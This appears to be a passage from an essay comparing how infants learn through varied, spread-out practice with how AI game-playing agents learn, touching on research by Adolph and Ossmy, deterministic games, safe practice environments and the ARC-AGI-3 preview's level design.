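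Sutton is largely right about walking. Infants take thousands of steps without copying anyone's exact movements, and no adult could tell them which muscles to use. His view fits toys less well, because what preschoolers do with a toy depends heavily on what an adult has shown them. A learner can also combine imitation with trial and error, as a young zebra finch does when it practises a song it has heard.

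In a 2026 ICLR talk, Karen Adolph made the case for infants' practice to machine-learning researchers. Besides the robot results, she stresses in her abstract that infants spread their practice over time and that their bodies and skills keep changing as they learn. A girl whose legs have grown can't be sure that last month's way of stepping off a kerb still works, so she has a reason to try it again, whereas a program's controls normally stay the same throughout a game.

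A child's movements also vary from one trial to the next without the child trying to vary them. In a game without chance events, a program that repeats an action in the same situation gets the same result. Once the program has learned that, repeating the action provides 0 bits of information. A programmer who wants the benefits of varied practice has to supply the variety, as Ossmy and colleagues did when they trained simulated robots on infants' winding paths.

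Infants can usually make mistakes without much harm, partly because adults keep them away from dangers such as stairs. An agent in a simulation can too, because it can start again. But an agent that works with a company's real files can't safely delete them to see what happens, so somebody would first have to give it a copy to practise on.

Carers also feed infants and choose much of what they get to try. Game designers choose a little of what agents try. In the ARC-AGI-3 preview, each game had eight to ten levels, and each level introduced something new, so a player could learn one thing at a time. Outside games, problems come in a helpful order only if someone arranges them that way.

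A toddler also keeps much of what she learns. If she discovers on a pointless walk that the rug slides, she can use that the next week when she runs to her mother. Frieder's agent doesn't train the underlying model on the games it plays, so it keeps what it discovers only in its files. An hour of aimless play would help it later only if it could use those files again and the next game had something in common with the last.
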